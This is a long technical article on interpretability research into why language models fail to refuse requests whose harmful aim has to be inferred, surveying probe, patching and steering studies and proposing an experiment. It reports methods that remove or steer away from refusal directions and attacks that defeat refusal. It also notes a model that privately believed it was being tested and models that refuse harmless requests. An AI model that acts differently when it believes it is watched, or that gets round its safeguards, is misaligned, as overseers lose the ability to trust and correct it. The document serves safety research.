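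To find where in the reasoning trace the outcome settles, the researchers selected requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome settled gradually, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's description of its refusals as reversible. The first sentence often settled the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model's traces).

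Openings that described someone asking for the harmful thing usually led that model to refuse, while openings that treated the task as the model's own often led it to comply. In the library example, the first kind would be "Someone wants the room on Monday" and the second "I'm trying to book the room for Monday". For one request, two such openings had average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. Both kinds had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate the same larger model.

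Both openings stated the harmful aim, so the model did not have to infer it from separate parts, and every layer could process the words. The cases where the model complied therefore look more like labelling or routing failures than composition or timing failures.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the reasoning trace's text from that of the activations in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered its activations away from refusal. Steering reversed 39 per cent of the refusals when they kept the original trace and 70 per cent when they removed it. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, 94 per cent of the refusals were reversed. When they kept that new trace but stopped steering during the answer, 48 per cent were reversed. The text alone could therefore change about half the outcomes,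 and the original trace helped to sustain refusal under steering. The study covers only one model.

This double support may explain why removing the refusal direction is less reliable in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing it reduced refusals in all four of their models, but less consistently than Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. The removal also usually lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. Directions computed from the end of the prompt and from the trace generally had low cosine similarity, so an experimenter who tests only the prompt direction could miss a refusal that develops during reasoning.

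### How early the outcome settles

The trace can affect the outcome even if most of its sentences have no effect. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the final-layer state at the first token of the trace in four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted eventual refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the token itself predicted almost nothing. Within the prompt, the signal was weak until near the end, where it rose sharply.

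They also cut traces at several points and generated eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight,

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

The score measures how evenly eight answers to a prompt split between refusals and non-refusals. It is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all eight have the same outcome. After a fifth of the reasoning trace, the average score was already below 0.2 in every model. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

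The probe result is weaker evidence of an early decision than it seems. Models refuse some requests much more readily than others, so a state that encodes how harmful a request is could predict the outcome before the model has decided whether to refuse. The continuation test avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same request. Its result is also compatible with the findings of Yamaguchi and colleagues, since the first fifth of a trace includes the opening sentence, and they chose requests with unusually variable outcomes.

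Other choices also seem to form early. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often predict whether a model would call an external tool before it had written any reasoning. Steering changed the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that followed the reasoning traces of seven models stopped improving at predicting harmfulness after about 1,000 tokens, while probes for mathematics were still improving at 4,000.

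If a model infers a harmful aim only halfway through its written reasoning, the outcome may already be settled. The inference would then come too late in the text, rather than too late in the layers. But Ri and colleagues pooled their prompts, so their results don't show whether outcomes settle as early when the model has to infer the aim. Fu and colleagues found gains from more reasoning effort, which suggests that later reasoning can still matter in such cases.

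### Where the refusal signal drops

A harm signal can be present when the model finishes reading and then have little effect on the first word it writes. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They extracted a refusal direction v for each layer of the chat models and measured

refusal strength at a token = average over all layers of (h · v)

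The distilled models' scores stayed fairly close to the chat models' scores while the models read harmful prompts, but were well below them at the first written token. On 100 harmful prompts per pair, the gap grew by 20 per cent of the typical size of the scores in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair, 100 per cent in the 14-billion pair and 189 per cent in the Llama pair.

The signal was there but the opening didn't reflect it, which looks like a routing failure. The drop may also come partly from a habitual way of starting to reason. The distilled models nearly always opened with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused, and the distilled Llama also showed a drop on harmless prompts.

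Adding the refusal direction at that one token lowered the share of harmful answers from 49 to 15 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 7 per cent in the distilled Llama. The first token is therefore a good place to influence the outcome, but the result is weaker evidence that the drop caused the harmful answers, because adding a refusal direction can produce refusals whatever the original fault was.

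In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a last-layer probe to separate refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary UltraChat answers, then applied it at every token. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose during reasoning and levelled off near that of safer models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the reasoning trace. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop there.

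A small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score at those closing tokens. Switching off some of these heads reduced harmful answers to below 10 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the score drop less and the model refuse more often, so longer reasoning doesn't help every model.

If the probe measures refusal, the late drop in its score is an override, meaning that a refusal signal forms and other signals then outweigh it. But the probe's two training sets also differ in subject matter, so it may partly measure harmful content. In that case, the high score during reasoning shows that the model recognises harm, and the drop is closer to a routing failure, in which that recognition doesn't lead to refusal. Either way, the model seems to have recognised the harm long before it answered.

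The two studies tested some of the same distilled models, but one reports a drop as soon as the model starts writing and the other reports a high score through most of the trace. The signal could fall at the first token, recover during reasoning and fall again at the end. However, one study averages over all layers and the other uses only the last layer, so neither curve can simply be treated as a continuation of the other.

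### What a written judgement does to the safety signal

For written reasoning to repair a missing harm label, a judgement in the text has to change the internal signal, and the change has to last until the answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, followed such a signal through the traces of Qwen3-4B. They computed a safety direction v from matched safe and unsafe requests to a music assistant. For each reasoning step s, they averaged the states of its tokens into one vector h_s and calculated

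safety signal at step s = cos(h_s, v)

A higher signal means the model's state is closer to its usual state on unsafe requests. Halfway through some reasoning traces, the researchers inserted a false statement that a harmless request broke the rules. When the request was for classic rock songs, the signal rose and stayed high, and the model declined to recommend any. The signal rose only briefly when the request was for a bar-crawl playlist, and the model wrote the playlist.

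So a written judgement can produce a lasting safety signal, which is needed to repair a labelling or timing failure, but the signal can also fade within a few steps. The researchers sorted the cases beforehand by whether inserted errors affected the model's final decision, so we should partly expect a longer-lasting signal in the affected group. They also selected the direction for its effect on refusal, so it may track refusal as much as danger. Because the inserted judgement was false, the test doesn't show how long the signal from a correct judgement would last when a request is harmful.

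### Training a model to state the aim first

A more direct approach is to make the model state the user's aim in writing first. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 mini to do this. They used about 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones, each followed by a description of the user's aim and then a suitable answer. The trained models resisted disguised requests much better, and two of the three also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful.

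In the two open models, training weakened the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The average states for harmful and harmless requests were closer together there than in the original models, and removing the direction stopped fewer refusals. The logit lens showed that the original Llama favoured "I", a common start to a refusal, on harmful requests and "Here" on harmless ones, while the trained version favoured words such as "first" and "the" on both.

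The states for harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups in Llama's middle layers. The distinction seems to have remained while the choice between refusing and complying moved later, since both kinds of response now began by stating the aim. A weak refusal direction at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't by itself establish a routing failure in a model that reasons first. The groups also reveal little about inferred harm, because the harmful requests were openly harmful and differed in topic from the everyday instructions they were compared with.

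Prompting an untrained model to state the aim first worked less well. The stated aim often missed the hidden harm, so a composition failure can persist even when the model writes before answering. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, a prompted model could name the harm correctly and still comply, which suggests a routing failure or an override.

Yeo and colleagues also gave the original models disguised requests that they had previously answered, this time with the aims written by the trained models. Harmful answers became much rarer in Llama and almost disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini. These two models could evidently refuse once the text stated the aim, so their earlier failures probably arose before routing, in composition, labelling or timing. The written aims helped Qwen much less, which suggests that its refusals were also weak when the harm was explicit. But the aims stated the harm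 plainly, so they supplied familiar cues for refusal as well as the missing inference.

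## What a probe or a patch can and cannot prove

Results from experiments on internal states often have more than one explanation, as does the effect of the written aims that Yeo and colleagues supplied. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies harm, and a patch may restore a refusal by disrupting the model.

### Accurate probes that don't detect harm

A linear probe has a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in a state, so with only a few dozen training examples it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. On the questions about Chinese censorship, Frank's probes for political sensitivity reached 100 per cent accuracy, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. The difference appeared only when Frank left a whole subject out of training and tested the probes on it. The real probes were still 91 to 100 per cent accurate, while the probes trained on shuffled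 labels fell to chance.

Leaving a subject out of a probe's training data doesn't remove cues that all subjects share. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found such cues when testing probes for harmful requests. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to the network, scored 84 to 100 per cent on the same kind of test.

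Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. In the library example, this would turn "Book the room for Monday" into "Book the room for Tuesday". They also paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure. The table shows how often the probes classified each version of the AdvBench requests correctly.

| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, new structure |
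|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

When the harmless rewrites kept the original structure, the Llama probe classified 79 per cent of them as harmful. Probes also misclassified 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words. These probes had learned to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions, which they could do from phrasing alone. The results therefore show only that the probes didn't need a representation of harm, and the networks may still have one.

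Accuracy also fell sharply on new collections, but this drop is harder to interpret. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified 94.6 per cent of a new harmless collection but only 0.4 per cent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Each test set contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the result depends heavily on the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses both harmful requests, even though it ranks them above the harmless ones and so has a perfect AUROC.

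David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead. They trained probes on 12 of 13 prompt collections and ranked the harmful prompts in the remaining collection against a fixed pool of harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on HarmBench was about 0.81, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had classified at most 29 per cent of HarmBench correctly. Part of the improvement may come from more varied training data, but the earlier probes' low accuracy probably overstates how much information they had lost.

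Kwon's harm probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an average score of 0.97 on AdvBench but 0.49 on harmful prompts with different wording. Harmless prompts that sounded harmful averaged 0.21. The probe separated these from the differently worded harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.79, so it responded to more than alarming words, but a threshold of 0.5 would suit only AdvBench. Training on a mixture of sources made the probe more sensitive but raised its false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts from 12 to 64 per cent. An experimenter who applied the original probe to disguised requests could easily see a low score and conclude that the harm signal was missing, when only the phrasing had changed.

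### A result withdrawn because the probe had seen the requests

Testing a probe on altered versions of the requests used to build it can introduce a less obvious error. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction from requests in ordinary writing and applied it to the same requests in a changed written form. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models tested, which suggested that the harm signal had survived the change.

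The probe's training data included the ordinary version of every test request. When a model can decode the changed writing, its state for each request resembles its state for the ordinary version, so a probe can succeed by matching individual requests. When Zhang and colleagues tested the probe only on requests left out of its training data in both forms, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than on new requests in ordinary writing. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. They withdrew the result.

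Their other checks had missed the problem. The probe passed a comparison with shuffled labels for 14 of 15 written forms, but passed a stricter comparison, with forms that the model couldn't decode, for only two. Even the stricter baseline is misleadingly low, because a probe can match requests across forms only if the model decodes them.

The same error could easily occur in a study of inferred intent. If an experimenter trains a probe on 100 stated aims and tests it on those same aims split into pieces, the probe may just recognise the topic of each request. The test aims must not appear in the training data in any form. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the changed writing degraded the harm signal or left it intact but unused. They think the lower scores are evidence of degradation, but they had only 100 requests of each kind and ran no causal test.

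### What a silent probe could mean

A probe trained on stated harm may give low scores to inferred harm even when the network represents it. Suppose harmless requests produce the state (0, 0), stated harm produces (5, 0) and inferred harm produces (0, 5). A probe trained on the first two uses only the first number, so it gives inferred harm the same score as a harmless request. Zhang and colleagues made a related mistake in their records. When a probe failed its validity checks, their software entered "no" for every request, so a missing measurement looked like evidence that the model hadn't decoded the text.

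Training one probe on stated harm and another on inferred harm, then testing each on both, helps distinguish a missing signal from one that is encoded differently. The tests use aims absent from the training data and include harmless counterparts of the same form. The AUROC values below are invented. Each column gives the kind of harm used for training, then the kind used for testing.

| Invented model | Stated, stated | Stated, inferred | Inferred, inferred | Inferred, stated |
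|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In model A, stated and inferred harm share a direction. Model B encodes them differently, so components that respond to stated harm may not respond to inferred harm. In model C, the probe trained on stated harm probably relies on wording that requests with inferred harm lack, while the probe trained on inferred harm detects a signal common to both. Model D has no linear signal for inferred harm at this layer and position. It could still have a nonlinear signal, or a linear one elsewhere, so the experimenter would have to repeat the grid across layers and tokens before concluding that there is none.

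A high score in the third column needs a further check, because the probe may combine the pieces itself, as it could in the spoiled-food study. The library example allows a stricter test. The concert is on Saturday or Sunday, and the booking is for one or two days later.

| Concert | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Sunday, open | Monday, closed |
| Sunday | Monday, closed | Tuesday, open |

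Suppose a probe can only add a score for the concert day to a score for the delay:

score = a(concert) + b(delay)

The two closed cases contain each concert day once and each delay once, and so do the two open cases. Their total scores are therefore equal:

a(Saturday) + b(two) + a(Sunday) + b(one) = a(Saturday) + b(one) + a(Sunday) + b(two)

On real states, the probe can score both closed cases above both open ones only if the network has combined the day and the delay in some way. The network might only have formed features for particular pairs of words, so a further test could use concerts on Thursday or Friday and delays of three or four days, which follow the same pattern. If the probe still picked out Monday, that would be much better evidence that the network had worked out the resulting day.

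The experimenter also has to avoid prompting the inference. David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input, then read the state at the end of the instruction. In Llama, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points when the classes were "malicious" and "benign" and by 3.6 when they were "A" and "B". Adding an unrelated sentence instead made almost no difference. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the request to classify rather than from the class names.

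In Gemma, the instruction also made the harm directions from different collections more similar, and the AUC on a collection left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. That is useful for a monitor, but a state read after such an instruction may contain a judgement that the model wouldn't have formed while just answering. It therefore can't show what information is available to the model when it refuses a request without the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes read harmfulness itself.

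### A readable signal and an unused one

A valid harm signal may still not influence the answer, because much of what the network represents at the words of a request produces little variation at the decision token. It is also hard to show that a signal is unused, as another of Kwon's results illustrates. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered nearly every harmful request under an attack that acted only after the model had read the prompt. The harm probe averaged 0.975 on the requests the model answered and 0.966 on those it normally refused.

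This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model recognised harm and ignored it, because Kwon read the state at the end of the prompt, which this attack can't affect. Nearly every request also had the same outcome, which left almost no variation for the harm signal to explain. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29, and the probe's score predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The sample is small, but the signal seems to have had some connection with refusal that the stronger attack hid.

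Kwon also looked for a signal of the decision to refuse. A probe on the whole state predicted refusal with a score of about 0.85, but no single direction scored above 0.73, and steering along the candidate directions didn't control refusal. Information can be readable from many numbers together even when there is no single direction to test. A failed steering experiment in such a model is therefore weak evidence of a routing failure.

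The layer where a signal is clearest may be a poor place to intervene. The informal forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* describes two nearly perpendicular refusal directions for different kinds of harm in a Gemma model with about 40 layers. The researchers could separate the directions at layer 20, but intervening on one of them had the clearest effect in layers 25 to 31. One of the two seems to reflect mostly vocabulary. The researchers can't yet show that the two directions have different causes, and they give no effect sizes.

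### Patches that disrupt the model

Kwon's patching experiments included a control with harmless prompts. Under the strong attack, replacing the state at the start of the response with the average state from harmful prompts brought refusals back in 100 per cent of cases. Using the average state from harmless prompts also produced 100 per cent refusals, at every layer. The first result therefore does not show that the patch restored missing information about harm. Inserting any state from the end of a prompt seems to have interrupted the answer, after which the model fell back on refusing.

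A narrower patch had a smaller but more informative effect. Kwon added only the harmfulness direction across the response and compared the effect with that of adding random perpendicular directions of the same length.

| Test | Harmfulness direction | Random directions, average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 48% refused | 14% refused |
| 100 requests not used to find the direction | 42% refused | 13% refused |

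In the main test the difference was 34 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 46, so information about harm contributes to refusal here. Disruption could account for the other 14 points. Refusal rates for the 24 random directions ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, so an experimenter who tried only one could have concluded that the harmfulness direction explained all of the effect or none of it.

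Comparing patch positions provides another control. Adding the harmfulness direction over the first half of the response restored 42 per cent of refusals, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored only 6 per cent, even at double strength. If the patch had disrupted the model equally wherever Kwon applied it, the two halves should have given similar results.

A patch can also have a specific effect unrelated to refusal. When Kwon stopped the early part of the response from attending to the attack's text, refusals rose by 21 points. The same change in a base model without safety training reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64 to 25 per cent, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64 per cent. The attack evidently works largely by getting the model to continue a text in the direction it has started, which doesn't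 require suppressing any safety mechanism. Without the base model test, the rise in refusals could have been mistaken for evidence of such a mechanism.

### Unchanged answers and backup components

Internal scores can mislead in the opposite direction when a patch changes them but not the model's answers. When Frank altered the gate head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused 32 of the 33 prompts it had refused before, although the gate affected later heads. The gate may still play a part in refusal, because other components may compensate for the change.

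For example, suppose a refusal needs a total signal of at least 3, and two heads each supply 4. Removing either head leaves 4, so the model still refuses, while removing both leaves 0. An experimenter can measure this dependence as

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

If the effect is the fall in the refusal rate, the interaction is 100 − 0 − 0, or 100 percentage points. Someone testing one head at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

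When Frank altered ten heads across several layers, only 8 refusals out of 33 remained, which is consistent with backups of this kind. Of the 15 requests that the two conditions had in common, 11 changed from refusal to another kind of answer and none changed the other way, so different samples of requests don't explain the drop. But many small contributions could produce the same result without any head standing in for another. Frank didn't alter each of the ten heads separately in this test, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

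It is also hard to find the right group of heads. Frank first ranked the heads in Qwen3-8B using 24 pairs of questions. Across random resamples of those pairs, two lists of the top ten heads by direct attribution typically shared about eight heads. A ranking based on a small set of requests can therefore miss a head that matters, and a backup head outside the chosen group could keep the model refusing.

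### Repairs that refuse too much

A patch that changes a model's answers still has to change the right ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested this for steering methods meant to repair unsafe behaviour. The paper uses "activation patching" to mean these repairs, rather than copying states between runs to trace causes. Its benchmark contains 400 cases of harmful answers, 50 from each of eight open models.

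For each case, the researchers generate 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its harmful words in an innocent context. They then calculate two scores:

correction = harmful prompts refused / 20

preservation = harmless neighbours not refused / 10

The 20 harmful prompts are the original prompt and its variants. In the library example, a good repair would make the assistant decline every rewording of a request to book for Monday, but still accept a Tuesday booking and answer a question about Monday's opening hours. A repair that made it decline everything would score 100 per cent for correction and 0 for preservation.

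Canesse and colleagues applied four steering methods to four of the models. Some methods that strongly suppressed harmful variants also made the models refuse many harmless neighbours, even when scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Stable scores on a general capability test therefore can't show that a patch is precise. The benchmark includes only requests with a clearly harmful aim, so it doesn't measure how well the same methods would repair a model's failures to infer harmful intent.

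Zhang and colleagues found that models can refuse just as indiscriminately without any patch. When requests were in the changed written form, the four models they tested refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful ones, but also 30 to 99 per cent of matched harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 per cent of both. In ordinary writing, it had refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

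The text around the requests caused much of this. When Zhang and colleagues kept that text but left the requests in ordinary writing, Llama refused 83 per cent of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 12 per cent, almost the same as without the surrounding text. Copying a state from one of Llama's refusals into another run might therefore transfer a reaction to the format rather than a judgement about harm. Testing harmless requests in exactly the same format would reveal this.

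### Turning activations into text

Probes require the experimenter to choose a property in advance, and an inferred aim may not match any label the experimenter thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no such label. It uses two copies of the language model under study and trains them together:

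1. The verbalizer receives a state h from the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new state, h′.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make h′ as close as possible to h.

The verbalizer does better when its description carries more of the information in the state, because everything has to pass through that description. For the library assistant, it might write that the user wants a room on a closed day, even though nobody trained a probe for closed days.

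The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. They revealed traits that the models could infer from context, such as a user's occupation. Inferring an occupation is close to inferring a purpose. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Other methods supported the case studies.

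However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth, so a description could include a false detail and still produce a state close to the original. The verbalizer is also a language model and could do some of the inference itself. If the state separately encodes a concert on Sunday and a delay of one day, the verbalizer might write "Monday" even though the original model had never combined them. A probe that adds up the pieces has the same problem, but it may be worse here because a language model can combine information in far more ways than a linear probe can.

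An experimenter could test the description by changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in it, using the reconstructor to produce a state from each version, and adding the difference to the original model's state. If the assistant then accepted the booking, and equally large changes to irrelevant details had no such effect, the description would have identified something the model uses.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. If such a method produces a description of the model's state that doesn't mention a user's harmful aim, the model may have failed to infer the aim, or the method may have left it out.

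## An experiment that would locate the gap

Fu and colleagues showed from models' answers that models refuse requests less often when the harm must be inferred than when it is stated. Other researchers have measured or altered nearly every internal signal that refusal might depend on, but mostly using requests that state the harm. The experiment proposed below would combine these two lines of work. Nobody seems to have run it, though each step adapts a published method.

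### Four versions of one request

The requests should differ only in whether the aim is harmful and whether the text states it or leaves the model to infer it. In the library example, the assistant could receive a short list of events: a concert on Sunday, and a delivery, a lecture, the cleaning and the booking, each on one of four other dates. Every request ends with "Please confirm the booking." The booking's date determines which version of the request it is.

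| | Closed day | Open day |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | on Monday | on Tuesday |
| Inferred | one day after the concert | two days after the concert |

The other three events take the remaining dates, so all four versions have the same words and the same length. Because "Monday" appears in every version, an assistant that reacted to the word alone would decline all four. In half of the sets, the concert is on Saturday, so "two days after" is the closed day and "one day after" is an open one.

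Kwon used a similar design in the study of users who want appreciation or criticism. The messages in each pair ended in identical words, and only an earlier clause showed which the user wanted. On phrasings left out of training, a classifier that counted words scored 48 per cent, about chance. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 74 per cent at layer 6 and 100 per cent at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the user's wish, the probe already scored 100 per cent at layer 6. A very strong signal in the earliest layers may therefore come from the words rather than from an inference.

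The ending has to be identical because readings at the last token can depend on what that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the token ending the instruction explained the readings along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

Real harmful requests are harder to match, because stating a harmful aim often takes words that a harmless request wouldn't contain. Kwon found that some purposes can't be expressed without telltale words. In those cases, experimenters can still match the length and ending of the versions and report how well a word-counting classifier separates them.

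### Scoring the first words

The experiment only needs to establish whether the model begins to refuse, so nobody has to collect harmful answers. A suitable score compares two possible openings:

s = log P(refusal opening) − log P(ordinary opening)

In the library, these could be "I'm sorry, the room is closed" and "Your room is booked". If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.004, s is log 50, or 3.9. The score should cover whole phrases because "I'm" can also begin a helpful reply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied states from harmful requests into harmless ones, and some copies made "I'm" likely, but the model continued with "happy" instead of "sorry". The experimenters would also stop the model after 20 tokens and check whether it was still refusing.

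A graded score is more informative than a count of refusals while the experimenters are still looking for the fault. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute a little each, and a yes-or-no score registers only the one that happens to cross the threshold. They prefer differences between logits or log probabilities, but warn that a patch that damages the model can also change such a difference. The experimenters should therefore check the probability of each opening separately. The choice of score can affect the results, as in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), where scoring by probability made the last token of a sentence's subject look more important than scoring by logit difference did.

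A model can also respond safely without refusing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, applied a refusal detector and a safety classifier to 91,090 responses to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses, and in 92 per cent of those the classifier rated the response safe although it contained no explicit refusal. The proposed score would locate failures to refuse, some of which are safe responses.

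The effect of an intervention on the inferred harmful request is then its recovery:

R = (patched − inferred) / (stated − inferred)

Each term is an average of s over all pairs of requests, because calculating R separately for each pair could produce an enormous value when the scores for stated and inferred harm are almost equal. If the average s is 4 for stated harm, −2 for inferred harm and 1 after a patch, R is 3/6, or 0.5. An R of 1 means the patched model begins to refuse as readily as when the text states the harm. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a similar fraction and argues that it reflects a patch's success better than counting changed answers.

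### Three readings

Before changing anything, the experimenters would look for three signals at every layer:

- the assembled aim, which in the library is the day of the booking
- harmfulness
- refusal

The important positions are the token that completes the aim, the last token of the shared ending, and the template tokens after it. The probes need the precautions that earlier tests showed to be necessary, most importantly training on aims that don't appear in the test.

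The model refuses some requests whose harmful intent must be inferred and answers others. If the harm signal is equally strong in both groups, a weak signal can't explain the difference. Comparing inferred with stated harm would also help show whether the slow rise reported in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* is specific to inferred harm or occurs with any harmful request.

In Kwon's experiment, steering changed the replies only some layers after the probe could identify the user's wish. Kwon had no matched case in which the model normally acted on the wish, and so couldn't tell whether this lag was the fault or an ordinary feature of steering. The stated requests in the proposed experiment provide that case.

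### Copying whole states

The broadest intervention copies the entire state from the stated harmful request into the inferred one, one layer at a time, at the positions of the shared ending and the template.

Lee and colleagues did something similar in October 2026 with two versions of the same model, one that refused harmful requests and one that no longer did after further training. They ran both versions on identical text and replaced the second version's state at one layer with the first version's, both while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. In their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which cover three training runs, the share of requests refused depended sharply on which layer's state they replaced.

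| Layer copied | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0–5% |
| 15 | 77–91% |
| 18 | 90–93% |

Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where copying the state brings refusals to half the level reached by copying the last layer. It was layer 15 in all three runs, and it stayed there when they set the threshold at a quarter or three quarters. Across the six models they tested, the average transition depth ranged from 47 to 81 per cent of the way up the network. Copying a state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so disruption from the copying itself is unlikely to explain the result.

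In the proposed experiment, a sharp transition wouldn't by itself identify the failure. A state copied at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have computed, including the aim, the harm signal and perhaps part of the refusal. Recovery would therefore rise with depth whether the inferred request had failed at composition, labelling, timing or routing. The transition is more useful for estimating how early the harm signal must arrive to affect refusal. If copying works from layer 15 but not from layer 12, then somewhere between those layers the states at the end of a stated request begin to contain enough to produce a refusal. If the harm signal reaches the same positions in the inferred request only at layer 22, it probably arrives too late to affect refusal.

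Copying states in the opposite direction, from the request with inferred intent into the one with stated intent, tests which states refusal normally depends on. Backup components can hide part of the effect, but in work cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, these components made up for only about 70 per cent of what was lost, so the rest should remain visible.

### Narrower interventions

Four smaller changes to the inferred request test separate steps between the aim and the refusal:

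1. **Back-patching.** Copy a late state of the inferred request into an earlier layer at the same position.
2. **Adding harmfulness.** Raise the harm signal to its usual level for stated harm, first below the heads that help to turn harm into refusal, and then above them.
3. **Restoring the heads' inputs.** Give those heads the states they receive in the stated request, while every other component keeps its original input.
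4. **Adding refusal.** Add the refusal direction. This is a positive control, and it should work whatever the original fault was.

The second step needs a carefully chosen dose, since a large enough push can start a refusal in a model that normally ignores the signal. If m is the average projection for stated harm at that layer and position, the experimenters would set

h_new = h + (m − r̂ · h) r̂

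With m = 5 and a projection of 2 in the inferred request, this adds 3 units. If the projection is already 5, this adds nothing, which is right because the signal isn't missing. The second and fourth steps are separate tests because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that only the harmfulness direction tends to change a model's judgement of a request.

The experimenters should choose the heads using only stated requests, because otherwise they may pick heads that just happen to explain the gap. They also need many requests, because part of Frank's ranking of heads changed with the set of questions.

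In some models, a single direction may capture too little of the state to restore refusal. Lee and colleagues tested copying only the main direction of the difference between their two versions, as well as copying the whole state. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, copying the whole state restored 95 per cent of refusals, while copying the single direction restored at most 3 per cent. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 13B, both restored 100 per cent. So if adding the harmfulness direction has no effect on requests whose harmful intent is inferred, the experimenters must check that changing the same component affects refusal of requests whose intent is stated, or they could mistake a poor direction for a routing failure.

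The experimenters would need to compare the effect of each copied state with that of a state copied from the matching harmless request, and the effect of each added direction with those of many random directions of equal size. To limit the search in back-patching, they would choose one pair of layers using half of the aims and report its effect on the other half.

### What each failure predicts

The predictions below assume that only one step has failed. "Recovers" means an R well above its control.

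| Reading or intervention | Composition | Labelling | Timing | Routing | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled aim | Absent | Present | Present, perhaps late | Present | Present |
| Harmfulness | Absent | Absent or weak | Late, or at the wrong token | In time and in place | In time and in place |
| Refusal | Absent | Absent | Absent or late | Absent | Forms, then fades |
| Whole states copied | Recovers from the deadline on | Recovers from the deadline on | Recovers from the deadline on | Recovers from the deadline on | Little effect |
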